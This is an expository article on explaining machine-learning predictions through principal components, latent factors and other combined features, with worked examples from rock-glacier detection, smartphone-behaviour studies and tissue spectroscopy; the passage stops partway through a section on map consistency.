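# Explaining models through principal components, latent factors and other combined features

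## What it means to explain a model in different features

A machine-learning model takes in a list of numbers and returns a prediction. Explainable AI is research that tries to show people why a model made a particular prediction. Its most common product is an attribution, which divides the model's output into contributions, one for each feature. The features are usually the model's inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph or the columns of a table. An explanation can instead use other quantities, such as combinations of the inputs or attributes with ordinary names.

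In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) examined why ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. ResNet50 normally takes in images of 224 by 224 pixels, so an attribution over pixels consists of about 50,000 scores, which researchers display as a heatmap. The heatmap for this photograph shows where the important pixels are, but not whether the colour of the ground, the texture of the suit or the outline of a leg pushed the prediction towards "shovel". Fel and colleagues then explained the prediction using visual concepts extracted from the network's internal computations. The two that stood out were dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow from a driveway.

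According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heatmaps for photographs of quite different bird species tend to highlight the head or upper body and look almost identical. Pixel-based explanations are also poorly suited to questions about fairness. In *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020) ask whether a person's age or gender influenced a prediction about their face, but no single pixel represents a person's age.

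Tables can be just as hard to read. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) showed child-welfare screeners how each feature contributed to a risk score. The model was a linear regression, which specialists regard as easy to explain, but it used more than 400 features, and most of the screeners' confusion came from the features. One was "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Combining inputs doesn't always help. In a project on complications after heart surgery, the same team found some aggregated features harder to interpret than the original signals. Security analysts also found raw network logs more useful than the statistics that the model used.

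### Original and explanatory features

The original features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, are the model's inputs, and $f(x)$ is its prediction. The explanatory features, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_k)$, are the quantities used to state the explanation. They may be the same as the original features, but $k$ is usually much smaller than $n$.

An encoder is a function that turns $x$ into $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of the input, $\tilde{x}$. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns both functions at once by being trained to reproduce its inputs from a compressed representation. Each coordinate of that representation is a latent factor. The difference between $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ is the reconstruction error.

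Explanatory features can also describe the inside of a network. Fel and colleagues write the network as two stages, $f(x) = h(g(x))$. The first stage, $g$, computes the numbers at an intermediate layer, called activations, and the second, $h$, turns them into the prediction. A concept direction is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent something a person can recognise, such as dirt.

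Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes; some papers call it fidelity. Interpretability is how well the intended reader can understand and use the explanation. Christoph Molnar's online chapter *Interpretability* gives two definitions from the literature: how well a person can understand the cause of a decision, and how consistently a person can predict the model's result. The second is easier to measure, because an experimenter can count correct predictions.

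An explanation can be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a judge who receives such an explanation along with a prediction about reoffending. They call convincingness "plausibility" and want researchers to evaluate it separately from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

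### Principal components

Principal component analysis, or PCA, replaces a set of correlated measurements with a few weighted sums. Take an item with original features $x_1, \dots, x_p$, each expressed as a distance from its average in the dataset. The item's score on component $k$ is

$$t_k = a_{1k}x_1 + a_{2k}x_2 + \dots + a_{pk}x_p .$$

The weights $a_{jk}$ are the loadings. PCA chooses the first set of loadings to make the scores vary as much as possible across the dataset. The squares of the loadings must sum to 1, since otherwise making the weights bigger would raise the variance. Each later component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components. If $S$ is the covariance matrix of the original features, each set of loadings $a$ solves $Sa = \lambda a$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of that component. Dividing $\lambda$ by the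 total variance gives the component's share.

PCA includes a decoder, which multiplies each score by its loadings and adds up the results, $\tilde{x}_j = \sum_k a_{jk}t_k$. This recovers the original features exactly if the sum includes all the components. With only the first $q$ components the result is approximate, but no other $q$-dimensional linear approximation has a smaller total squared error.

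In *Principal component analysis*, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) analyse 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, each with nine measurements. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance. All its loadings have the same sign, so it is a weighted average of the measurements, which Jolliffe and Cadima interpret as overall size. The second accounts for 16.7%. Its loadings are negative for the three length measurements and positive for the six height and width measurements, so it describes an aspect of shape. Together, the two components keep over 95% of the variance in the nine measurements, and a palaeontologist can interpret both.

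People chose the names by looking at the loadings. This gets harder as the number of measurements grows, because many measurements have sizeable loadings in every leading component. Jolliffe and Cadima describe a trade-off between interpretability and the variance explained. In their example of winter air pressure at 1,008 points across the Northern Hemisphere, the first component accounts for 21% of the variation. A simplified version, with many loadings forced to exactly zero, accounts for 17% but isolates one recognisable pattern, the north–south pressure difference over the Atlantic.

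Variance depends on the scale of measurement, so analysts usually standardise features that come in different units before running PCA. PCA ranks directions by how much the data vary along them and does not take into account how a model later uses those directions.

### Dividing a prediction among features

Once someone has chosen the explanatory features, a rule has to divide the prediction among them. The most popular rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a team's earnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their widely used SHAP method on it. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ features and $v(S)$ the payoff when only the features in the subset $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

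$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So the Shapley value is the feature's marginal effect, averaged over every order in which the features can be added.

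Suppose the payoff is 10 with no features, 14 with only the first, 12 with only the second and 20 with both. If the first feature is added first, it contributes 4 and the second then contributes 6. In the other order, the second contributes 2 and the first contributes 8. Averaging over the two orders gives the first feature a value of (4 + 8) / 2 = 6 and the second a value of (6 + 2) / 2 = 4. These values sum to 10, the whole gain from 10 to 20. Alone, the features contribute 4 and 2. The remaining 4 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley rule splits it evenly.

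Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up feature effects, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the attributions sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

The proof does not define the payoff when a feature is absent, and most models need a value for every input. One common choice is to fill the gaps with values from other examples in the data and average the predictions. Another is to average only over examples that match the features still present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two methods give the same result only when the features are statistically independent, and neighbouring pixels, for example, are not. They conclude that no attribution method is free of such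 assumptions. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Another reason to change features is to reduce computation. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and fifty have more than a thousand trillion, so nobody computes exact Shapley values for an arbitrary model over 50,000 pixels. De Mijolla and colleagues move to a short list of latent factors both for this reason and because people can read the list.

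### Where the new features come in

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguished the features a model uses from what they called interpretable representations. They argued that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user will understand it, even if they can see every weight. A text classifier may compute with word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words, while its explanation refers only to the presence or absence of each word. For images, they used super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels.

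Their method, LIME, switches off random selections of words or patches, turns each selection back into a text or image that the model can take in, and records the predictions. It then fits a simple weighted sum, $g$, to those predictions, giving more weight to versions close to the original input $x$. The explanation is the $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches the model in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the input, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. In practice the penalty is a cap on the number of words or patches. Ribeiro and colleagues called this the fidelity–interpretability trade-off. They also gave an example of what their own features could not express: if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches will explain why, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

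LIME explains a finished model in new features by mapping those features to the model's inputs. Encoders and decoders make this possible with latent factors. The analyst changes a factor, decodes the result and runs the model on it. The model doesn't change, but every prediction in the explanation is made on a decoded input, so a poor decoder can lead to a bad explanation of an ordinary model.

The features can also be changed before training, by building the new ones into the model. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper, notes that people rarely look at images pixel by pixel and proposes models of the form $f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$. Each $h_i(x)$ is the degree to which some concept is present, and $\theta_i(x)$ is its weight for this input. The model therefore has to use the explanatory features to make its prediction. This approach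 requires control over training. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a claim of built-in interpretability needs the same testing as any other explanation.

A third option is to re-express the activations inside the network instead of the inputs. Non-negative factorisation writes the activations as sums of non-negative amounts of a few parts, and sparse autoencoders learn many directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

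Finally, people can supply the features as labels. *Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) explains a classifier of facial attractiveness through attributes such as "smiling", "arched eyebrows" and "wearing earrings". These labels need no interpretation, but no function can recover an image's pixels from a label like "smiling", because many different faces fit it. An analyst therefore cannot simply switch "smiling" off and run the model again.

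### Testing whether the explanation follows the model

One way to test faithfulness is to check how much the model's predictions change when its input is reconstructed from the new features. The analyst encodes each input $x$, decodes it to get a reconstruction $\tilde{x}$, and compares $f(\tilde{x})$ with $f(x)$ over many examples. For features inside a network, the analyst replaces the original activations with the reconstructed ones and runs the remaining layers.

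A small reconstruction error does not guarantee that the information a model uses has been kept. In the fossil data, the teeth that probably belong to one species separate from the rest mainly along the second component. A model that sorted the teeth into those two groups would depend heavily on shape. Rebuilding the data from the first component alone would keep 78.8% of the variance but remove most of the information that model would use.

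Passing the test means that the explanatory features together retain what the model uses. To check whether the explanation has picked the right ones, researchers remove a feature that it ranks as important and see whether the output changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this into two measurements for heatmaps. Deletion blanks out pixels, starting with the most important, and tracks the probability of the predicted class, such as "goldfish". A steep fall is a sign of a good heatmap. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, this time looking for a steep rise in the probability.

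But a half-erased picture is unlike anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a network may classify an oval patch on a plain background as "balloon". In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the missing pixels. Even for a linear model, replacing pixels with zeros and replacing them with random noise give higher scores to different methods. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the image similar to the training data. Setting a latent factor to an unusual value and decoding the result can also produce an input unlike the training data.

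*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists several ways to repair insertion and deletion tests, including ROAR, which retrains the model on the altered inputs, and ROAD, which fills the gaps with estimated values. The original tests are still common. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses them with two kinds of replacement because the scores are sensitive to the choice. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) finds that explanations optimised for these tests can keep a high score even after the researchers disable the internal features that supported the original prediction. The score reflects which pixels control the output during the test, but the network may have reached its answer on the intact picture in a different way. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose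 something.

Neither the rebuilding test nor the removal test involves a human reader. Petsiuk and colleagues left people out on purpose, because a network may recognise cows by the grass around them, and a human judge would mark down an explanation that correctly showed this. But without readers, the tests cannot detect an explanation that nobody understands. For example, an encoder that leaves its input unchanged has zero rebuilding error, but the reader still has to interpret the same 50,000 pixels.

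An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached them.

Understanding has to be measured separately, commonly by forward simulation, in which people see an input and its explanation and predict the model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that compared such predictions with faithfulness scores across several image tasks and found no clear link between the two. For some datasets, people predicted less accurately with the explanations that scored higher. The explanation methods also differed in appearance and complexity, so faithfulness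 may not have been the cause.

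## Reading a finished classifier along principal components: rock glaciers in satellite images

A rock glacier is a mass of ice-rich frozen ground that creeps down a mountainside. No ice shows on its surface, so it looks more like a lava flow than a glacier. The main clue in a satellite image is a pattern of ridges and furrows. *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* (Brenning, 2021) uses principal components to explain a model that detects rock glaciers in the Andes of central Chile, without retraining it.

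The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Brenning trained it on 1,000 labelled points, half of them on rock glaciers. Each point has 46 features. Six describe the terrain: elevation, slope angle, potential sunshine, and the average slope, height and area of the catchment. The other 40 describe the texture of the satellite image around the point. They come from Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction. Brenning used five widths, from 5 to 50 metres, and two filter shapes, and summarised the responses of each combination over all directions by their minimum, median, maximum and range.

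The forest classified 80.1% of points correctly when Brenning tested it across two sub-regions. Guessing would score 50%. A forest with only the terrain features reached 75.9%, and one with only the texture features 69.6%.

Many of the texture features nearly duplicate one another. Each texture feature's strongest correlation with another feature is at least 0.80, and the median of these strongest correlations is 0.92. For the terrain features, the median is 0.60. No terrain feature has a correlation above 0.32 with any texture feature.

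### Effect plots when features move together

An effect plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature changes. The most popular kind is the partial dependence plot. To find its height at a value $x_s$, the analyst sets feature $s$ to that value in every row of the data, leaves the other features alone, runs the model and averages the predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}(x_s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_s,\, x_C^{(i)}\bigr),$$

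where $x_C^{(i)}$ stands for the other features of row $i$.

Partial dependence is unreliable when features are strongly correlated. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, gives an example with 200 points scattered closely around the line $x_2 = x_1$. To compute the curve's height at $x_1 = 0.3$, partial dependence pairs 0.3 with every value of $x_2$ in the data, although the points with $x_1$ near 0.3 all have $x_2$ near 0.3. Most of the predictions it averages are therefore in regions where the model had no training data, and a flexible model such as a decision tree can predict almost anything there.

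Averaging the predictions only over rows whose actual $x_1$ is near 0.3 is not a good remedy, because the plot then mixes the effects of the two features. Even if the prediction depended on $x_2$ alone, the plot for $x_1$ would slope, because $x_2$ rises with $x_1$.

Apley's solution, the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, averages differences between predictions. The analyst cuts the range of feature $s$ into intervals with boundaries $c_0, c_1, c_2, \dots$ and, for each row in an interval, calculates how much the prediction changes when the feature moves from the lower boundary to the upper one. The height of the plot at the end of interval $m$ is the sum of the average changes up to that point:

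$$\mathrm{ALE}(c_m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in N_k}\Bigl[f\bigl(c_k, x_C^{(i)}\bigr) - f\bigl(c_{k-1}, x_C^{(i)}\bigr)\Bigr] - \text{constant}.$$

Here $N_k$ is the set of rows in interval $k$, $n_k$ is their number, and the constant centres the curve on zero. Each row moves only a short distance, so the model rarely has to predict far from its training data. Because the other features stay the same within each difference, their own effects cancel.

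This is still the usual advice. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, recommends partial dependence only for independent inputs and ALE for correlated ones. But both curves are estimated from limited data, and *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) finds that sample size and feature interactions affect their errors differently.

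ALE plots did not solve Brenning's problem, because there were still 46 of them to interpret. Many of the texture curves seemed to run in the same direction, but Brenning could find no overall pattern to describe. Each curve also shows the effect, often tiny, of changing one texture feature while the features that nearly duplicate it stay fixed.

According to Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, the most common importance scores are unreliable for highly correlated features because they too require predictions far from the data. Versions that avoid this can make correlated features look much less important than they are. Zhu and Apley propose a score based on ALE that avoids both problems. It still gives one number per feature, so Brenning's model would have 40 scores for texture alone.

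### Changing the coordinates and keeping the forest

Brenning's method leaves the forest as it is and changes the coordinates in which people look at it. Let $T$ be an invertible function that turns the original features into explanatory features, $z = T(x)$. Invertible means that each $z$ leads back to exactly one $x$, through the inverse function $T^{-1}$. Putting the inverse in front of the trained model $f$ gives a new function,

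$$g = f \circ T^{-1}, \qquad g(z) = f\bigl(T^{-1}(z)\bigr),$$

which takes in explanatory features and returns the original model's prediction.

With PCA, $T$ is the encoder and $T^{-1}$ the decoder. Brenning keeps all the components, so $g(T(x))$ equals $f(x)$ for every input.

To draw a partial dependence plot along the first component, the analyst

1. calculates all the component scores for every row of the data;
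2. replaces the first score in every row with one chosen value;
3. converts the altered rows back into the 46 original features;
4. runs the forest on them and averages the predictions.

This gives one point on the plot, and repeating steps 2 to 4 with other values gives the rest. For an ALE plot, the analyst moves the score only between the two ends of a narrow interval. The forest always receives ordinary features. Brenning's software package, wiml, wraps a trained model in this way so that unmodified standard explanation tools work on it.

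An explanation of a new forest trained on the components might not hold for the forest already in use. A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time, so a tree trained on components draws its boundaries in different directions. Training a new forest would have been simpler, and here its accuracy was only slightly lower (0.791, against 0.801 for the original), but in Brenning's experience components can make predictions worse, and people who examine a finished model often can't retrain it.

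### Stripes and slopes

Brenning first ran PCA on all 46 features. The first two components accounted for 63.6% of the variance and the first six for 83.7%. Plots for three components covered 71.6%, but these components mixed terrain with texture, which made them harder to name.

The next version, structured PCA, kept the two groups apart. It applied PCA to the 40 texture features and left the six terrain features unchanged. In matrix form,

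$$T(x) = \begin{pmatrix} A^{\top} & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_{\text{texture}} \\ x_{\text{terrain}} \end{pmatrix},$$

where $A$ contains the texture loadings and $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The weak correlations between the groups made this reasonable statistically, and a geographer would in any case think of slope and surface pattern as separate things. The first two texture components accounted for 72.2% of the variance in texture, and the first six for 89.5%.

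Brenning named the components from their loadings. The first is close to an average of all the texture features, so it measures how striped the ground looks overall. The second contrasts the minimum and median responses of the elongated filters with everything else, and Brenning interprets high values as a sign of incoherent patterns without a distinct, repeated stripe. The third compares responses to wide and narrow stripes and reflects the size of the ridges or other linear structures.

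The ALE plots along these components show that the forest gives a higher probability of a rock glacier where the ground is more striped overall. High scores on the second component go with a lower probability, which Brenning explains by erosion gullies and jagged rock slopes, whose lines don't repeat in the same direction.

Brenning also measured permutation importance, the loss in performance from shuffling one feature's values among the rows. Slope angle ranked first. The first two texture components also ranked highly, while the later components contributed much less. Every individual texture feature had scored low because the forest's reliance on texture was spread over many similar features.

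It is less clear how well people understand these plots. Brenning writes that specialists could interpret the main components, and *The wiml Package* (2021), Brenning's guide to the code, adds that experts can explain the six plots to an educated audience. Both claims are expert judgement, as Brenning did not ask readers to predict the forest's output from the plots. "Overall stripedness" is easy to grasp, but to understand the second component's name, readers need to know what a low median filter response looks like on the ground.

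A later conference abstract, Brenning's *Novel approaches to model assessment and interpretation in geospatial machine learning*, reports that the method also condensed a land-use model with 64 correlated features into a few diagrams.

### The same prediction divided in two ways

Changing coordinates leaves every prediction the same but can change the explanation a great deal. Take the model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, and suppose that PCA has produced these two components:

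$$z_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The first measures the overall level of the two features and the second measures the difference between them. Solving for the original features gives $x_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $x_2 = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Substituting these into $f$ gives

$$g(z) = 2\sqrt{2}\,z_1 + \sqrt{2}\,z_2 .$$

Both formulas are plain sums, so each term is a feature's contribution relative to an input of zero.

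| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Prediction | From $x_1$ | From $x_2$ | From level $z_1$ | From difference $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Both divisions add up exactly to the prediction, but a reader would draw different conclusions from them. At (2, 2), a reader would conclude from the original features that $x_1$ matters three times as much as $x_2$, but from the components that only the overall level matters. At (2, 0), the whole prediction comes from $x_1$ in the first division, while two thirds of it comes from the overall level of both features in the second, even though $x_2$ is zero.

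The two contributions differ because they remove different things. Removing $x_1$ at (2, 0) sets it to zero, and the prediction falls from 6 to 0. Removing the level component sets $z_1$ to zero but keeps the difference, which changes the input to (1, −1). The prediction there is 2, a fall of 4. Both numbers are correct. If the two features rise and fall together in the world, the component version describes a more natural change, but it doesn't show that the model weights them unequally. An auditor checking whether the model used $x_2$ at all would need the original features.

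For cases where the components are hard to name, Brenning offers another choice of $T$, called orthogonalisation. It keeps one familiar feature, $x_s$, and removes from each of the others the part that a straight line through $x_s$ can predict:

$$z_s = x_s, \qquad z_i = x_i - b_i x_s .$$

With standardised features, $b_i$ is the correlation between $x_i$ and $x_s$. The inverse adds the removed part back, $x_i = z_i + b_i z_s$, so when the analyst changes $x_s$, the correlated features change with it. In the example above, if the two features have a correlation of 0.9, keeping $x_1$ gives $g = 3.9z_1 + z_2$. The slope for $x_1$ rises from 3 to 3.9 because it now includes the effect of the accompanying change in $x_2$. The plot's axis is still labelled "$x_1$", so a reader unaware of the transformation could easily mistake 3.9 for the effect of $x_1$ alone.

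Brenning extends the idea to any path through the data. An analyst could follow the average of a group of features, or a straight line from the typical measurements of asphalt to those of water.

### Unrealistic inputs and missing components

Brenning argues that principal components make partial dependence plots safer because the components are uncorrelated. If the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, the components are also independent, so the analyst can freely combine one row's first component score with another row's second. With other distributions, the components may still depend on each other even though they are uncorrelated.

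Suppose a dataset has three equally common kinds of row, with component scores (−2, 1), (0, −2) and (2, 1). The correlation between the two scores is zero, but the first score completely determines the second, which is 1 when the first is −2 or 2, and −2 when the first is 0. To compute the partial dependence at a first score of 0, the analyst pairs 0 with the second scores 1, −2 and 1. Two of these three pairs never occur in the data, and $T^{-1}$ converts them into combinations of original features that never occur either.

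Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) list this confusion of zero correlation with independence among the common mistakes in explaining models in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. They recommend checking the data with at least one measure that detects curved relationships. Brenning's guide to the code notes that the relationships among the texture features are reasonably close to linear, which reduces the risk. But it goes too far in suggesting that shuffling uncorrelated components no longer creates unrealistic inputs. For example, a filter's minimum response over all directions can never be greater than its median, but $T^{-1}$ does not enforce this rule, so a row built from the scores of different places could break it.

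Structured PCA also does not address correlations among the terrain features. Shuffling slope angle, the feature ranked most important, can still put a steep point in a catchment that is otherwise almost flat. The ALE plots are less affected because they move each row only slightly along one axis.

The plots also leave out part of the model. The three components from the first PCA cover 71.6% of the variance in the features, but the forest may rely on the rest, as with the fossil teeth. Brenning does not report how many predictions would change if the other 43 components were set to their averages. The low importance of the later texture components is somewhat reassuring, but it applies to the structured version and was measured by shuffling, which has the weakness described above.

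Even when a component is plotted, the plot may hide some of its effects. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome that falls by 6 for each unit increase in one feature when a second feature is negative, and rises by 6 when the second is positive. The partial dependence plot for the first feature was almost flat because the two effects cancelled out. They suggest drawing a separate curve for each row, which makes such interactions visible. With only a few components, an analyst can also look at them in pairs, as Brenning did for the first two texture components. The 46 features would have made 1,035 pairs.

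### Combining features with the outcome in view

Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, criticise Brenning's approach because PCA ignores the outcome and its components combine too many features to interpret easily. They instead summarise a group of related features, such as all the measurements of how someone uses apps, with sparse supervised PCA. This method looks for weighted sums of the features that depend as strongly as possible on the outcome, whether the dependence is linear or curved. A penalty on the size of the loadings pushes many of them to exactly zero, leaving fewer features to interpret.

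The combined features effect plot has one point for each row of the data. In an illustration with six rows, Au and colleagues give three features the loadings 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The first row has the values 1, −1 and 2, so the horizontal position of its point is the weighted sum 0.3 − 0.6 + 1.0 = 0.7. To find the vertical position, the analyst copies those three values into all six rows, leaves the other features unchanged and runs the model. The predictions are 0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and their average, 0.5, is the vertical position.

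Unlike Brenning's method, this one needs no inverse. The group's values come from a real row and stay together, so they cannot form impossible combinations or become fractions where a whole number is required, though they may still fit badly with the other features in the rows that receive them. The result is a cloud of points, because rows with the same weighted sum can have different values in the group and therefore different average predictions. The closer the points lie to a curve, the more of the group's average effect the weighted sum captures.

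Au and colleagues tested their choice, sparse supervised PCA, on simulated data with 50 features, five of which determined the outcome through a weighted sum. They compared three ways of recovering that sum's effect in 100 random forests. Sparse supervised PCA reconstructed the sum with an average squared error of 0.7, compared with 1.9 for sparse ordinary PCA, and its plots followed the true upward trend. The third method, totalvis (Seedorff and Brown, 2021), draws curves along ordinary principal components, much as Brenning does, and almost half of its curves sloped downwards.

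The test was hard for PCA, which favours groups of features that vary together. The two features with the most weight on the outcome, apart from one tie, were among those least correlated with the rest. The downward slopes may also be weaker evidence against PCA than they seem. Reversing the sign of every loading gives an equally good principal component, so readers can interpret a curve's direction only by checking it against the loadings. Still, the simulation supports Au and colleagues' objection to ordinary PCA.

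Au and colleagues then applied the plot to a study that used 1,821 measurements of smartphone behaviour to predict how conscientious people had rated themselves. App use was the most informative group. In the 2022 journal version, Au and colleagues give its first component as

$$0.42x_1 + 0.12x_2 + 0.55x_3 + 0.71x_4 ,$$

where all four features are daily averages of weather-app use, some of them for weekdays or weekends only. People with higher scores got higher predictions for conscientiousness. Au and colleagues suggest that conscientious people may like to be prepared for bad weather. Heavier overall phone use and more music listening both went with lower predictions.

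"Weather-app use" is much easier to name than any of the texture components, because the original features already had readable labels and only four of them remained. The effect is very small. The average prediction rises by roughly 0.03 across the whole plot, while the model's typical error is about 0.7 on the same scale. Au and colleagues present such plots as a source of hypotheses for further research, and a small effect may be enough for that.

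Sparse supervised PCA chooses its weighted sums by their relationship to the recorded outcomes. The analyst uses the model only afterwards, to calculate the heights of the points. If the model relies on features that have little to do with the true outcome, the penalty may therefore remove those features from the plot.

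## Mapping component explanations back to the original inputs: tissue spectra

A spectrum records how strongly a material scatters or reflects light at each of many wavelengths. It can contain hundreds of numbers, but specialists can read it because many substances produce peaks or dips at known positions. Fat, for example, absorbs light near 1,200 and 1,700 nanometres. Spectra are easier to interpret than their components, whereas the rock glacier components were easier to interpret than the original texture features. A clinician can check a claim about fat's absorption bands but can do little with an explanation that component 4 raised the probability of a lesion.

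As with the texture features, Shapley values for individual wavelengths can spread the credit for one band over many near-duplicates, because neighbouring wavelengths respond to the same molecular vibrations. *SPEAR* (2026), a paper on diffraction and spectroscopy data, calls the result physically ambiguous. The division can also change each time the model is retrained.

*SHAPCA* (Zhang, Rossberg and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on components, explains the classifier's predictions in terms of those components, and then converts the explanation into wavelengths, a step called back-projection.

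### From spectrum to components and back

The first of Zhang and colleagues' two datasets contains 484 Raman spectra of cheek tissue from 77 patients. Raman spectroscopy measures how much the molecules in a sample shift the frequency of scattered laser light, in units of cm⁻¹. Each spectrum was labeled healthy, potentially malignant lesion, or "potentially malignant healthy". Zhang and colleagues dropped the third class because it did not clearly belong with either of the others. They split the data by patient, so no patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

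The second dataset has 5,215 reflectance spectra, from 355 to 1,850 nanometres, of six materials that surgeons encounter in bone operations. Five are animal tissues (cortical bone, trabecular bone, bone marrow, cartilage and muscle) and the sixth is bone cement. Zhang and colleagues split these data by sample, which is a less strict test if several spectra came from the same animal.

Zhang and colleagues use sparse PCA, which, like the supervised version in the smartphone study, sets many of the loadings to exactly zero. A common version finds scores $T$ and loadings $W$ that minimise

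$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - TW \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_{k,j} |w_{kj}| ,$$

where each row of $X$ is a spectrum and $w_{kj}$ is the loading of wavelength $j$ in component $k$. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the size of the loadings, and a larger $\alpha$ produces more zeros. The method also limits the size of the scores, since otherwise it could avoid the penalty by shrinking the loadings and enlarging the scores to match. Zhang and colleagues tuned sparse PCA and the classifier together, preferring sparser components when accuracy was similar, and settled on 10 components with $\alpha = 1$.

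Sparse components can be hard to interpret. In *All sparse PCA models are wrong, but some are useful. Part III*, Camacho, Smilde and colleagues (2025) report that the results can be complex even for simple data. Their earlier papers in the series found that sparse PCA has trouble recovering components whose loadings overlap, and that some algorithms create artefacts in the later components. Overlap is common in tissue spectra, where several substances contribute to the same region.

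The 10 scores go into either a random forest or a support vector classifier, which separates the classes with the widest-margin boundary. Shapley values then divide each prediction among the components. Zhang and colleagues calculated them with an exact algorithm for the forest and a sampling approximation for the support vector classifier. At this stage the explanation uses the classifier's own inputs, so no decoder can distort it.

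Back-projection gives wavelength $j$ the score

$$\Psi_j = \sum_{k} \phi_k\,|w_{kj}| ,$$

where $\phi_k$ is the Shapley value of component $k$. If a component contributes 0.2 to the prediction and a wavelength has a loading of −0.5 in it, the wavelength receives 0.1. To explain a single spectrum, Zhang and colleagues do this separately for the components that support the predicted class and those that count against it. To explain a class, they first average the Shapley values over all the spectra that the model assigned to it.

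Each map overlays the scores on the spectrum. The more opaque a stretch of the curve, the higher its score. Red marks intensity that is higher than in other spectra, and blue marks intensity that is lower. In the map for one lesion, high intensity at 860–880 cm⁻¹ and low intensity at 1310–1360 cm⁻¹ are evidence for the correct class, while low intensity at 1020–1030 cm⁻¹ is evidence against it. The map for bone marrow highlights the two fat bands. The map for bone cement highlights a region near 400 nanometres, where the cement lacks the haemoglobin signal of living tissue, and another near 650 nanometres, probably because manufacturers add pigment to make the cement visible during surgery.

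A specialist can compare these statements with known chemistry, which would be impossible with component numbers. Zhang and colleagues call the display intuitive but did not test it with clinicians. To produce the colours, they normalise the component scores and then multiply them by the signed loadings. A component with very little variance can therefore affect the colour as much as a major one, and the colour may not match the measured intensity at that wavelength.

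### More consistent maps from less accurate models

Zhang and colleagues' main claim is that the maps change less when the model is retrained. They trained five models on different portions of the training data, explained all five on the same test spectra and compared the maps in pairs using cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\Psi_m, \Psi_n) = \frac{\Psi_m \cdot \Psi_n}{\lVert\Psi_m\rVert\,\lVert\Psi_n\rVert},$$

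which is 1 when two maps have the same shape and 0 when they have nothing in common. The baseline was SHAP applied directly to classifiers trained on the original wavelengths.

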